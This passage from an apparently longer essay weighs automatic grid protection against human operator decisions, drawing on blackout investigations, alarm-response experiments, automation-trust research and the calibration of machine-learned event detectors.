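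An hour is longer than any of the industrial minimums for a human response. But the operators did not know that their alarms had stopped, and a screen with no new alarms looks much as it would with a healthy grid. The regional coordinator could not make up for the lost alarms. *Causes of the August 14th Blackout*, by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, reports that the coordinator's state estimator, a program that works out the condition of the grid from measurements, was ineffective for most of the period from 12:37 to 15:34.

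Meanwhile the relays kept working. They correctly tripped lines that touched trees, because that contact is a real fault. But each trip pushed the line's current onto the remaining lines, and eventually a backup relay disconnected the Sammis-Star line although it had no fault. *DOE Report Says Blackout Was FirstEnergy's Fault* (Shepard, 2003) reports that this loss triggered the cascade because it cut the 345-kilovolt path into northern Ohio.

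A distance relay acting as a backup can mistake an overload for a fault, because low voltage and high current both reduce the impedance it calculates. Suppose it covers not only its own line but also the lines beyond, and trips after a delay if the impedance stays below 100 ohms. At 180,000 volts and 1,900 amps, the result is about 95, compared with 400 in normal service. The relay trips the line as if there were a distant short circuit, just when the grid most needs it. (These numbers are illustrative.)

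Different settings would have kept that line in service longer, but they would not have removed the overload. The Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* reports that the task force concluded FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout by disconnecting part of its system around Cleveland. Leaving that decision to people was sensible, because they had time to make it and cutting off a city's customers is unwelcome. It failed because they depended on an automatic alarm and had no warning that it had stopped working. Automatic load shedding based on substation measurements would not have needed the control room's computers.

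NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) objects to explanations such as "the alarm processor failed" and traces the causes to decisions by people and organisations, including poor tree trimming. That is fair as an account of responsibility. The alarm failure still matters when choosing between automatic action and deferring to a person, because any estimate of the chance that a person responds in time has to account for the chance that the alarm never reaches them.

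### September 2011: eleven minutes and an unknown deadline

On 8 September 2011, a 500-kilovolt line in the US Southwest faulted and tripped during maintenance work. Eleven minutes later, about 2.7 million customers had no power, including all of San Diego. The power the line had carried moved to smaller lines and transformers nearby, which overloaded and tripped in turn (Mirheydar, 2012, *September 8, 2011 Pacific Southwest Blackout Causes and Recommendations*).

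San Diego was importing almost half of its 4,300 megawatts that afternoon. As other routes tripped, the imports shifted to Path 44, five 230-kilovolt lines that run south from the Los Angeles area past the San Onofre nuclear plant. The overload triggered an automatic separation scheme at San Onofre, which cut San Diego off from the north. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC and NERC Release Report on the September 2011 Blackout* (2012) identifies that separation as the step that led to the complete blackout of San Diego and Baja California.

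During the 11 minutes, the regional reliability coordinator issued no directives and the grid operators in the affected areas took only limited action, according to Layton. Eleven minutes is about the shortest window in which any industrial rule relies on a person to act, and these operators would have had to agree on a plan across several companies.

They also did not know how long they had to act. NYSRC's *San Diego Blackout Presentation* (2023) notes that the California grid operator and the regional coordinator were unaware of the separation scheme. Operators normally have a while to respond before an overloaded line overheats, but here an automatic device was set to act much sooner.

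The scheme disconnected the five lines because leaving them connected could have damaged them or carried the overload north towards Los Angeles. But separation was drastic for a city that imported half its power. An automatic scheme that disconnected some customers in San Diego could have relieved the same lines and kept the power on in the rest of the city. If operators had known the existing scheme better, they might have disconnected some customers themselves, though I would not count on it in 11 minutes.

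### July 2024: data centres that protected themselves

On the evening of 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line in the eastern United States and caused a permanent fault. Relays cleared the fault normally, but about 1,500 megawatts of demand, mostly data centres, disappeared from the grid at the same time. The sites had switched themselves to their own backup power rather than being disconnected by grid operators.

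Two kinds of automation combined to cause this. Breakers on transmission lines often reclose after a trip, because most faults are temporary. This fault was permanent, so each attempt caused another voltage dip across the area. Many data centres count these dips, using logic that Bauer (2025) describes in slides for NERC as "3 strikes you're out". After a third dip in a short time, the site moves to backup power and stays there. Another set of slides by Bauer (2025) recommends that utilities consider such customers when they set up automatic reclosing.

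Suppose a needless switch to backup power costs a data centre's owner $10,000 in fuel and wear, and an interruption to the computers costs $1 million. For the owner, it then makes sense to switch automatically whenever the chance of an interruption is above about 1%. This calculation leaves out the effect on the grid when every other data centre nearby also switches.

Grid planners have long prepared for the sudden loss of generation, but not for losing this much demand at once, according to NS Energy's *NERC on data centres and grid voltage disturbances*. When demand drops suddenly, frequency rises because there is too much generation, and voltage rises because less power is flowing through the lines. Nobody else lost power in the 2024 event, but it mattered because of what a larger one might do.

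Another loss of about 1,500 megawatts followed in February 2025, and around 3,000 megawatts of data-centre demand left the grid on 22 July 2026, Power Magazine (2026) reports. The July loss was the largest such event in the territory of PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States. PJM's control room ordered generators to reduce their output and restored the balance between supply and demand within nine minutes, against a standard of 30.

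A fairly slow human response was enough here because the grid had the spare capacity to absorb the first shock. It will not be enough if the loss is large enough. The cheapest remedy is probably to change the data centres' settings. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, called the fault normal and complained that the sites were "disconnecting too early".

### How correct local actions add up

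A relay or a data centre's power supply acts on what it measures at one place. It cannot account for how many other devices are about to do the same thing, or how its own action will affect them. In 2024 the data centres all reacted to the same dips. In the other three events, the devices also triggered each other, because each trip worsened the high voltage (in Spain) or overload (in Ohio and California) that the next device was measuring.

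Trips of that kind keep spreading when each one sets off more than one other on average. Suppose 100 plants have overvoltage thresholds spread evenly between 420 and 440 kilovolts, which is 5 per kilovolt. If each trip raises the voltage by 0.1 kilovolts, it sets off 0.5 more on average, so the expected total is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ..., or 2 trips. If each trip raises the voltage by 0.3 kilovolts, it sets off 1.5 more on average, and the number of trips grows at every step until nearly all the plants have disconnected.

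The two cases differ in how strongly the grid reacts to losing a plant, though each plant is the same in both. A protection engineer cannot see this difference by inspecting a single relay.

By the same calculation, the two remedies for Spain have different effects. Better voltage control reduces the rise that each trip causes, which can turn a runaway into a couple of isolated trips. Correcting the settings raises all the thresholds to between 435 and 440 kilovolts. That prevents the early trips, so a grid with only this remedy would be safer at 420 kilovolts. But it also puts the thresholds of 100 plants within 5 kilovolts of each other, so once the voltage reaches that range, a rise of just 0.1 kilovolts sets off 2 more trips, and the grid would collapse faster at 436 kilovolts than it would with the old settings.

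Leaving trips to human operators would not solve this, because a plant operator with the same reading and no view of the rest of the grid would have the same reasons to disconnect, but would act later. To improve the outcome, someone has to look at the devices together and choose settings, delays and voltage support for the whole grid.

### What blackouts leave out

These four events are weak evidence against automatic trips, because investigators study failures and don't write long reports on lines that tripped correctly. At the 2024 rate, North American protection systems would have operated more than 150,000 times between the blackouts of 2003 and 2011, nearly always to clear a real fault.

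Even during the blackouts, some trips limited the harm. In 2025, the lines between Spain and France opened automatically when the two grids fell out of step. Only a small area of southern France lost power, and only briefly. Spain then used the connection to France to start restoring its own grid. Overvoltage trips also protect equipment. Spain had its transmission grid running again by about 4 a.m. the next day, but some areas could have waited much longer if the high voltage had destroyed large transformers, which can take months or more to build.

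The sample is also biased against human operators. Operators in Spain and France stopped two oscillations in the half hour before the collapse. If no blackout had followed, hardly anyone outside the two control rooms would have heard about it.

For these reasons, blackouts cannot show how often automatic action goes wrong, but they do show how much harm a wrong trip can do when it helps start a cascade. Any estimate of the average harm from a false action has to include that harm.

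The panel's recommendations include a way around the bias. Grid operators would check every unexpected generator trip in normal operation, when nothing else has gone wrong, and correct the settings that caused it. The railway transformers near Zaragoza would have been a good candidate for such a check, although operators would have had only 84 minutes to do it before the blackout.

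## How operators respond to alarms that are often false

The earlier calculations assumed an operator who acts on 95% of real alerts and 10% of false ones, but those figures were made up. Psychologists have measured how people respond when alarms are often wrong, mostly by testing students in laboratories. The people tested are usually worse at telling real alarms from false ones than the operator we assumed.

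### Responding as often as the alarm is right

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 undergraduates a demanding computer task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true, which is called probability matching. The other 10% responded to all of the alarms or none of them. In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, a dissertation on the same experiment, Bliss (1993) reports that the urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task also changed how often students responded, but only modestly. Making an alarm louder or redder therefore probably won't make up for a history of false alarms.

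Probability matching is a poor strategy when nothing distinguishes a true alarm from a false one. If 70% of alarms are true, an operator who responds to a random 70% of them is right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), compared with 70% for an operator who responds to all of them.

*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments with 256 participants in total. In the first, 56 students worked in a simulated chemical plant, where they did mental arithmetic to order supplies while an alarm system checked containers of the finished product. About six containers came past each minute, and students had five seconds to let each one through or send it for rework. They could not check whether the alarm was right.

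The alarm system was equally good in every group, catching 80% of bad containers and wrongly flagging 40% of good ones. The researchers changed only how common the bad containers were, and that alone moved the share of true alarms from 10% to 90%. (The middle column below is a calculation from those rates.)

| Alarms that were true | Containers that were bad | Response rate of students who answered some alarms and ignored others |
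|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 20% |
| 30% | 18% | 47% |
| 50% | 33% | 66% |
| 70% | 54% | 84% |
| 90% | 82% | No such students |

Most students either responded to nearly every alarm or ignored nearly all of them. In the two groups with mostly true alarms, 16 of 21 students responded to almost every one. In the other three groups, 16 of 35 ignored more than 90% of the alarms, another 16 mixed their responses, and 3 responded to nearly all. The group averages closely resembled probability matching, largely because they combined students who did opposite things.

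Far fewer people matched in this experiment than in Bliss's. One likely reason is that Manzey and colleagues gave their students 100 practice trials with feedback and then told them exactly how often the alarms were right, which operators in a real control room rarely know.

The experiment's scoring also gave students reason to ignore alarms that were probably false. A correct response earned two points and a wrong one lost two, so missing a bad container was no worse than reworking a good one. Ignoring alarms also left more time for ordering supplies. But if a missed threat does ten times as much harm as a needless action, an operator should respond even when only 10% of alarms are true. Students whose alarms were true that often responded to about 16% of them by the second half of the experiment, which was sensible under the scoring but would be dangerous in a plant.

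Plant operators may not ignore as many alarms. They know what is at stake, but every false alarm immediately loses them time, while a disaster may never happen in their whole career. Some may end up acting as if responding to a false alarm were as bad as ignoring a real one.

In the second experiment, students could check an alarm against the raw data, although this took time away from another task. They ignored far fewer alarms. That improvement held in the third experiment, where checking took more work, but the extra workload in the fourth experiment affected it. The improvement from checking is the most encouraging result in the series for keeping a person in charge, but the check has to fit within the alert window.

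### Compliance and reliance

In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer distinguishes two responses to an alarm system, compliance and reliance. Compliance is acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance is staying passive when it is silent. For example, a pilot complies with a carburettor ice warning by treating the ice when the warning comes on, and relies on the warning by not looking for ice the rest of the time.

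A rational operator would base compliance on the posterior probability that an alarm is true, and reliance on the probability that there is no threat when the alarm is silent. These probabilities can differ greatly for the same device. Only about 1% of the alarms from the earlier once-a-minute detector were true, but in a million checks it was silent 989,902 times and missed just one threat. An operator would therefore learn to ignore its alarms and trust its silence, and would be at risk of missing threats if it broke and went silent.

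The students in Manzey's first experiment seem to have noticed the difference. In four of the five groups, they overrode fewer than 10% of the green lights that marked a container as good. They overrode more in the fifth group, where only 41% of green lights were correct and two students ended up treating nearly every green light as an alarm.

Researchers disagree about whether compliance and reliance are separate responses. Under Meyer's account, false alarms mainly reduce compliance and missed events mainly reduce reliance. Manzey and colleagues list several studies that support this and several in which false alarms reduced both.

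Operator compliance makes it harder to choose how sensitive an alarm should be. Suppose a detector catches 90% of threats, and half of its alarms are true. An engineer lowers the threshold so that the detector catches 99% of threats, but now only 10% of its alarms are true. If equipment acts on the alarms automatically, the share of threats stopped rises from 90% to 99%. If the alarms go to an operator who matches probabilities, responding to half of them when half are true and to 10% when 10% are true, the share stopped falls from 45% (0.9 × 0.5) to about 10% (0.99 × 0.1), and the plant is much less safe.

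Real operators are unlikely to match that exactly. But a designer who makes an alarm sensitive as a precaution is relying on operators not to behave like Bliss's students.

### Trusting a poor aid too much

People can also respond too readily. In Meyer's earlier experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, students looked for a visual signal with the help of a warning indicator. Some of the indicators carried no useful information, and the students partly adjusted to this but kept responding to them until the end. The warnings were hardest to ignore when the display combined them with the information the students were supposed to judge for themselves.

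A 2007 literature synthesis by Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon found that diagnostic aids less than roughly 70% reliable could be worse than no aid. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a cockpit-alert study from the same year, puts the threshold at around 75%. It adds that people may keep depending on an aid below that level even if they would do better by ignoring it.

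The 70% figure can help identify bad aids, but an aid that passes it may still be unsuitable for a control room. Reliability here is the share of all cases that the aid gets right, whether or not it sounds an alarm. The once-a-minute detector is right in 99% of its checks, far above the threshold, yet 99% of its alarms are false. Threats are also much more common in most laboratory tasks than on a power grid.

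Excessive trust leads to two kinds of mistake, which psychologists call errors of commission and omission. An operator makes an error of commission by following a wrong recommendation, for example by disconnecting a healthy line because a model flagged it. An error of omission is a failure to notice something because the aid did not point it out. The mistake in FirstEnergy's control room in 2003 was almost purely one of omission, since the alarm screen had stopped working and the operators took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong.

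Omission is probably the harder of the two to prevent, because an operator can examine a wrong recommendation but has no prompt to look for a missing one. Requiring human approval before each action does not help with threats the system has missed, because there is no action to approve.

### Alarm floods

A single fault can disturb dozens of measurements, and each may have its own alarm. Under ISA-18.2, the industry's alarm management standard, an average of about one alarm every 10 minutes is acceptable for one operator, and two is the most an operator can manage. More than 10 alarms in 10 minutes counts as a flood. The 275 alarms in 11 minutes at Milford Haven came at 25 times the flood threshold.

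Even a mild flood of alarms can leave an operator too little time to respond. Suppose alarms arrive once a minute, and the operator handles them in order, spending 3 minutes on each. The operator finishes the first alarm 3 minutes after it sounds, and this response time grows by 2 minutes with each new alarm, reaching 9 minutes for the fourth and 11 for the fifth. If the allowable response time is 10 minutes, the operator will be too late for the fifth alarm and all later ones, although each would have been easy to handle on its own.

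An average alarm rate is a poor measure of this problem, because a control room could receive one alarm every 10 minutes for weeks and then 200 in a critical 15 minutes. Filtering and ranking alarms should help more than lowering the average, because operators can then deal with the urgent ones first.

*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated formaldehyde plant. The 92 participants, mostly chemical engineering students, were divided into four groups. The first group had an ordinary alarm system and paper procedures. The second had a system that filtered out less critical alarms, the third also had procedures on the screen, and the fourth had both of these plus an AI system. The AI system detected faults early, showed the participant what could happen and gave a shortened list of steps.

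Each participant dealt with three faults. The first two concerned the pressure in a methanol tank and produced few alarms. The third was a cooling system failure that set off a flood of alarms, and the participant had to spend 18 minutes keeping the reactor from overheating.

| Support added | Effect on the two simpler faults | Effect during the alarm flood |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm filtering | Little difference | Fewer errors, and control kept for longer |
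| Procedures on the screen | Faster response to one fault | No clear improvement |
| AI support | Faster reaction and recovery, and better overall performance | No clear improvement |

Only the simplest aid clearly helped in the hardest situation. This is consistent with the arithmetic of queues, but the evidence isn't strong. Amazu and colleagues made 31 comparisons between the first two groups, so one or two would probably look significant by chance. The difference in errors during the flood is one of the weaker results, with a p-value of 0.034. Each group also had only 21 to 23 people in the final analysis, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit from the AI during the flood.

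### Advice from AI when time is short

For the two simpler faults, the AI made people faster but did not measurably reduce their errors. Speed still matters for a short-window alert, because an operator who reacts sooner is more likely to act in time. But the experiment compared good advice with no advice, so it did not test whether participants would notice if the AI diagnosed the wrong fault. A participant who follows a shortened list of steps has less reason to look at the rest of the plant.

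Amazu and colleagues also tried to predict which participants would succeed. They built two statistical models from data that a control room already records, such as how quickly people reacted, how many alarms they acknowledged or silenced, and how many displays they opened. Some of these measures helped predict success. A plant might use such a model to call for help, or to let equipment act by itself, when the operator seems to be in trouble.

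This could work for events that last an hour. In a window of a minute or two, there would be little time left to use the prediction, because the model would need the operator's reaction time, which is known only after the operator reacts. Earlier researchers who tried to classify operators' workload from similar data reached only 61% accuracy, or about 72% with a model trained on a single operator, which is a weak basis for deciding who should control a reactor.

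Some recent work reveals little about how people respond to alarms because it uses simulated operators. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) examines how cybersecurity analysts should use the confidence scores of a model that detects network attacks. It treats missing an attack as ten times as bad as investigating a false alert. One simulated analyst escalated an alert only if the model's raw score was at least 0.7. Another escalated if the corrected probability of an attack was at least about 9%, or if the model was very uncertain, and had far lower losses.

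No human analysts took part, so the comparison is between two thresholds. It confirms that 0.7 is a bad threshold when a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm, which already follows from the arithmetic. It doesn't test whether a better display would persuade a tired analyst to escalate an alert that is 90% likely to be harmless. Chowdhury and Tanvir only propose an experiment to answer that question.

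### Better routine work and worse recovery

When equipment does more of the work, this changes what the operator can do if the equipment fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Their 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. A system had a higher degree of automation if it did more of a given step or also took over later steps, such as choosing and carrying out an action.

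For each experiment, the researchers ranked the systems by degree of automation and by how well people performed with them. They calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings agree completely and −1 if they are opposite. The correlation averaged 0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for performance after the automation failed and people had to take over. More automation also tended to reduce workload and people's awareness of what the system was doing.

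The trade-off was steepest when automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. In the six experiments that covered this change, the correlations were 0.68 and −0.90. The second figure rests on six experiments at most, so it is only a rough estimate. A plausible explanation is that people have to understand the situation to choose an action themselves, but need much less understanding to watch a machine choose.

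Requiring human approval often still leaves the choice to the machine. If a model recommends disconnecting a line and the operator presses "approve", the operator may be hardly better informed than if the machine had acted alone. Showing the operator the evidence and asking for a decision should preserve more understanding, but it takes longer.

An aircraft incident shows what a sudden handover from automation to a human can be like. Inagaki's *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* (2005) describes a Boeing 747 that lost power in its rightmost engine at 41,000 feet in 1985. The autopilot held the aircraft steady by lowering the left wing, but the pilots were concentrating on the falling airspeed and had no clear sign of how much it was correcting. When the captain disconnected the autopilot to fly manually, the aircraft rolled to the right and dived, and he regained control only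 at 9,500 feet.

For the fastest alerts, the lumberjack effect is a weak argument against automatic action, because nobody could take over in time. The effect matters more for jobs that operators could do themselves in 10 or 20 minutes, such as relieving an overloaded line, because they may have to take those jobs back.

It is also uncertain how well the effect applies to professionals. Fourteen of the 18 experiments included students. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested licensed nuclear operating crews in a full-scale simulator and varied how much a computer helped them carry out procedures. With more automation, the crews were no worse at handling failures and were more aware of the situation.

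Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. The failure in the simulator was a valve that did not close, while the computer that helped the crews kept working, so one would expect it to help them. The awareness measure covered which plant parameters were important, not their current values. The study had only eight crews in each condition and did not measure routine performance. The operators' own ratings also suggested that they did feel more out of the loop with more automation.

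The first objection seems decisive, because the lumberjack effect concerns automation that fails, and this automation did not fail. Still, Wickens and colleagues accept that their meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in realistic settings, and that the question remains open.

### Who should have the last word

In 2000, Neville Moray, Toshiyuki Inagaki and Makoto Itoh reported an experiment in which participants controlled a simulated process, and either they or an automatic system managed its faults. The researchers varied how reliable the automatic diagnosis was and how the faults developed. Participants had difficulty controlling the process while managing a fault, but they could prevent unnecessary shutdowns. The researchers concluded that automation must have the final authority when time is critical.

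Their conclusion is stronger than the results justify. A person who prevents needless shutdowns is useful, but whether that justifies the slower response depends on how much harm a shutdown does. The experiment supports automatic action when a fault develops too fast for a person to respond and a needless shutdown does little harm.

Reliability strongly affected participants' trust in the automation, but not their confidence in themselves. *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety* (Itoh, Inagaki and Moray, 1999) looked more closely at how trust changes when a machine can take over decisions in an emergency. Trust fell when the automation made a mistake and when the person disagreed with it, even if the automation was right.

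Some of the automatic safety actions allowed no human intervention. Participants kept their trust in these when the automation was perfectly reliable, but tended to lose some when it was highly reliable but made occasional mistakes. No real system is perfectly reliable. An automatic scheme can therefore lose operators' support by taking correct actions that they don't understand, and operators who distrust it may look for ways to switch it off. Promptly telling them what the equipment did and why would be an easy precaution.

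Overruling a machine that is right can be fatal. Inagaki describes the 2002 collision over southern Germany between two aircraft that both carried TCAS, the collision warning system. One crew received a TCAS instruction to descend, and the other received one to climb. The first crew descended, but so did the second, following an air traffic controller's instruction. Both aircraft would probably have been safe if the crews had followed the same source of advice.

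### Students, trained operators and simulators

The NRC collects data on human performance from several groups because each has weaknesses as a source. It uses controlled experiments with licensed operators, records of their training scenarios, and laboratory studies of novices from outside the nuclear industry. A newer programme tests novices and formerly licensed operators on nuclear tasks.

Students can be tested cheaply in large numbers, so experiments with them are good for finding out what affects behaviour. Several experiments with different tasks found that people respond less as false alarms become more common, and there is no obvious reason why licensed operators would not do the same. The size of the effect may differ, because operators have years of training and colleagues in the room, whereas the students in Manzey's first experiment had to respond to a new container every 10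 seconds for a few points.

Simulators come closer to the real work, but trained crews are scarce, so the studies are small. If a study of eight crews finds no effect, the effect may have been too small to detect. Crews in a simulator also expect something to go wrong, so simulators are a poor place to measure how someone responds at 4 a.m. after a month of false alarms. Logs from real control rooms could supply that evidence because they record every alarm and response, but companies rarely analyse them.

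*Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools in power grid operations* (Svensson, Borell and Osvalder, 2026) surveyed 15 Nordic grid operators. They regarded automation as essential for a grid with increasingly volatile generation, but worried about its reliability, stress and the skills they would need. Past experience with outdated systems and too many tools made them hesitant. A survey can't measure performance, but it can reveal problems that experimenters haven't thought to test. Although this sample is too small to represent the profession, the operators' complaint about too many tools is a caution against trying to fix an alarm problem by adding another screen.

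The experiments with students indicate the direction of the effect, and the work with professionals gives some reason to expect smaller effects. An engineer could not safely use either to estimate the chance that a particular operator will judge a particular alarm correctly.

### What human approval adds

When a decision is deferred to a person who either ignores too many alarms or accepts too many recommendations, that person responds to real and false alarms in much the same way.

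Suppose 100 alarms sound, 30 of them are real, and a missed threat does ten times as much harm (10C) as a needless action (C). The table compares automatic action with several kinds of operator. The operator who can check alarms acts on 95% of real alarms and 10% of false ones, as in the earlier examples.

| Who responds | Real threats not stopped | Needless actions | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
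| Equipment, automatically | 0 | 70 | 70C |
| Operator who approves everything in time | 0 | 70 | 70C |
| Operator who responds to a random 30% | 21 | 21 | 231C |
| Operator who can check, always in time | 1.5 | 7 | 22C |
| Operator who can check, in time for 60% of alarms | about 13 | about 4 | about 133C |

An operator who approves everything only adds delay, and one who matches probabilities does more than three times as much harm as automatic action. An operator who can check the alarms is much better than either, but must be in time for at least 83% of them to do better than automatic action. A record that "a human approved the action" doesn't show which kind of operator approved it.

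Defenders of human approval can fairly reply that most of these failings are fixable. Engineers can remove useless alarms, managers can train operators for failures of the automation, and designers can build better displays. The experiments offer some support for this. Manzey's students ignored far fewer alarms when they had access to the raw data, and filtering helped Amazu's participants during the alarm flood. None of the experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis trained people on failures of the automation, so its results may understate how well a well-prepared operator would recover.

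Better displays have a more mixed record. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) found that people performed better when they could see what the automation was doing to individual components. The third experiment did not find this benefit for automation that carried out procedures by itself, which is closer to what a system does when it acts on an alert.

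Training and filtering can make an operator both faster and more accurate. A way to check the alarm improves accuracy but takes time, so it helps most when the window is fairly long. When the window is only a few seconds, even a well-trained operator has no time to check and can only obey the alarm or ignore it.

When there is time, operators should check an alarm against a different source of evidence, such as a second sensor, a camera or a phone call to someone beside the equipment.

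## How warnings from learned models differ from relay trips

In most experiments on alarm response, researchers chose in advance what share of the alarms would be true. Users of a learned model have to measure that share. Until they do, they have only the model's score to go on, such as 0.9 for a likely failure. A relay either trips or doesn't, without giving a score.

### From sensor data to an alert

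*Method for Generating Expert Derived Confidence Scores* (Fallon, Yin and Anderson, 2022) describes a fairly simple detector for generator trips on the eastern US grid. It uses data from phasor measurement units (PMUs), sensors that take precisely timed grid readings, typically 30 or 60 times a second. When a large generator trips, the frequency falls across the whole grid, so even distant PMUs record the drop.

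The detector takes one minute of data on the grid's frequency and the difference in phase angle between places on the grid. It reduces the data to 28 numbers, called features, that summarise the shape of the curves. A support-vector machine, a standard type of learned classifier, then places the event on one side of a boundary fitted to past events. A formula turns the result into a score between 0 and 1. With only two classes, the usual threshold is 0.5, and a "generator trip" score above that produces an alert.

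The past events were 207 disturbances from the second half of 2018, which an engineer had labelled by hand.

| Actual event | Detector's answer: generator trip | Detector's answer: other |
|---|---|---|
| Generator trip (42) | 34 | 8 |
| Other frequency event (165) | 28 | 137 |

Fallon and colleagues call the detector 85% reliable, but these counts give about 83%, only slightly better than the 80% a detector would get by never raising an alert. Only 34 of the 62 alerts (55%) were correct. These events also came from the model's training data, and models usually do worse on new ones.

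A detector that needs a minute of data can inform an operator but can't stop a fast-moving problem. *Power System Event Identification based on Deep Neural Network with Information Loading* (2020) describes a quicker one. One second after an event began, its average F1 score was 0.87 for line events and 0.85 for generator events, and the scores stopped improving after two seconds. F1 combines the share of events caught with the share of alerts that are right, and a perfect score is 1. In the earlier 345-kilovolt example, the relay and breaker cleared a short circuit in 70 milliseconds, so this detector is too slow to replace them. It could be useful for problems that develop over several seconds, which are still too fast for a person to handle.

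*Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning in Power System Protection*, from the PSRC, an IEEE committee of protection engineers, points out that a relay is also a classifier. A distance relay relies mainly on one feature, impedance, which it compares with a threshold such as 32 ohms. Impedance indicates the distance to the fault, but learned features often lose any clear connection to the physics.

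The committee asks why a model that replaces a relay would classify any better if it uses the same features, and why anyone should expect it to work if it uses abstract features with no visible link to the physics. These are good questions, and they sometimes have answers. For example, a broken line lying on dry ground may draw only 20 amps, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in demand, so no current threshold works well. The high-frequency part of the signal may still reveal the arc, though no simple circuit equation describes it. The committee therefore prefers to add models where conventional protection is known to be weak, and to keep methods that work.

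Testing is also much easier for the relay. A technician can feed it signals equivalent to 31 ohms and 33 ohms and check that it trips only for the first. Since impedance has a natural order, a few tests near the boundary are good evidence of how the relay will respond to values on either side. For a learned model with 28 features, testing every combination of just ten values per feature would take 10²⁸ tests. Relays still go wrong, often because of incorrect settings, but someone can read the setting afterwards and see the mistake. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports one expert's view that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it did and why.

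### What a score of 90% should mean

A model is calibrated if its scores match how often the threat turns out to be real. For example, about nine in ten cases scored 0.9 should be real. Engineers check calibration by grouping past cases into score bands and comparing the average score in each band with the share of cases that were real. The decision rule depends on calibration because a score of 0.9 from an uncalibrated model could correspond to almost any value of p.

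Calibration alone doesn't make a model useful. About 20% of the events in the 2018 data were generator trips, so a program that gave every event a score of 20% would be well calibrated on that data but couldn't tell generator trips from other events.

It is also an average, and a good average can hide bad results on rare events, such as a few alerts from an unusual kind of disturbance among 1,000 alerts with a score of 90% (the numbers are illustrative).

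| Kind of event | Alerts scored 90% | Real threats | Share that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 950 | 880 | 93% |
| Rare | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

In the earlier example, automatic action needed a p above 64% if an operator would always act in time. By that standard, equipment should act on the common alerts but leave the rare ones to the operator. Both kinds have a score of 90%, so the score can't be used to tell them apart.

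Training tends to produce this problem because it adjusts the model to reduce its total error. If only 5 of 10,000 training examples show a certain failure, the model can get all 5 wrong and lose just 0.05 percentage points of accuracy. Collecting more examples is slow. Taghipourbazargani, Sankar and Kosut (2023), in *A Semi-Supervised Approach for Power System Event Identification*, explain that labelling PMU data takes a lot of work and that the type of event is often uncertain at the time. Their method makes better use of a small number of labels by also learning from unlabelled events, but it can't supply examples of events that have never happened.

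Missed threats are even harder to find. If the model gives a rare threat a score of 1%, it sends no alert, so checking only the alerts will never reveal the mistake.

### Asking an expert when the model will be wrong

At Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, Fallon and colleagues studied whether an expert could judge the detector's reliability better than its own score did. They showed 62 events, along with the detector's right and wrong answers, to a power engineer who had trained grid operators. The engineer sorted the events and looked for patterns in the errors. Electrical distortion, large spikes and bumps in the middle of the curve seemed to go with false alerts.

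The engineer then estimated, for 62 new events, how likely the detector was to classify each one correctly. The researchers tested how well each kind of confidence score predicted whether the detector was right. (A low p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce so strong a relationship.)

| Confidence score | p-value |
|---|---|
| Detector's own score | 0.002 |
| Expert's estimate | 0.29 |
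| Average of the two | below 0.001 |
| Estimate by a novice | 0.55 |
| Average of the detector's score and the novice's | 0.002 |

On its own, the expert's estimate didn't predict the detector's errors. Confidence was even slightly higher on events the detector got wrong, though that could easily be chance. The average of the expert's and the detector's scores did best, which Fallon and colleagues take as a sign that the expert added something.

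That may be right, but the evidence is thin. There was only one expert, and the researchers did not test whether the average was significantly better than the detector's score alone. A low p-value also doesn't show that a score is calibrated. Sorting 62 events into ten bands would have left about six in each, far too few to tell a rate of 80% from one of 95%.

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's press release *Want Better AI?* (2023) makes a much stronger claim. It reports that humans predicted the system's performance more accurately, and that the confidence score's accuracy doubled in some analyses when a human provided it. The release may draw on later work, but the 2022 results do not support that claim for the expert alone.

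The expert spent three hours on the 62 events, or about three minutes each. For a short-window alert, an expert would have to judge each type of event in advance and store the result, so a judgment would be least likely to be available for a new type.

### What can go wrong after deployment

A model can pass every test and then get worse because the grid changes around it, which engineers call drift. The expert in the 2022 study noted that the frequency drops faster after a generator trip when the grid has less inertia, meaning less energy stored in its spinning machines. The initial rate on a 60-hertz grid is:

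fall in hertz per second = lost power × 60 ÷ (2 × stored energy)

If a grid stores 500,000 megawatt-seconds and loses 1,000 megawatts, the frequency initially falls by 0.06 hertz per second. If solar and wind plants replace half of the spinning machines and add no inertia, the same loss makes it fall by 0.12 hertz per second. A model trained on the slower drops would have to recognise events unlike those in its training data, and it might still give a high score to the wrong answer.

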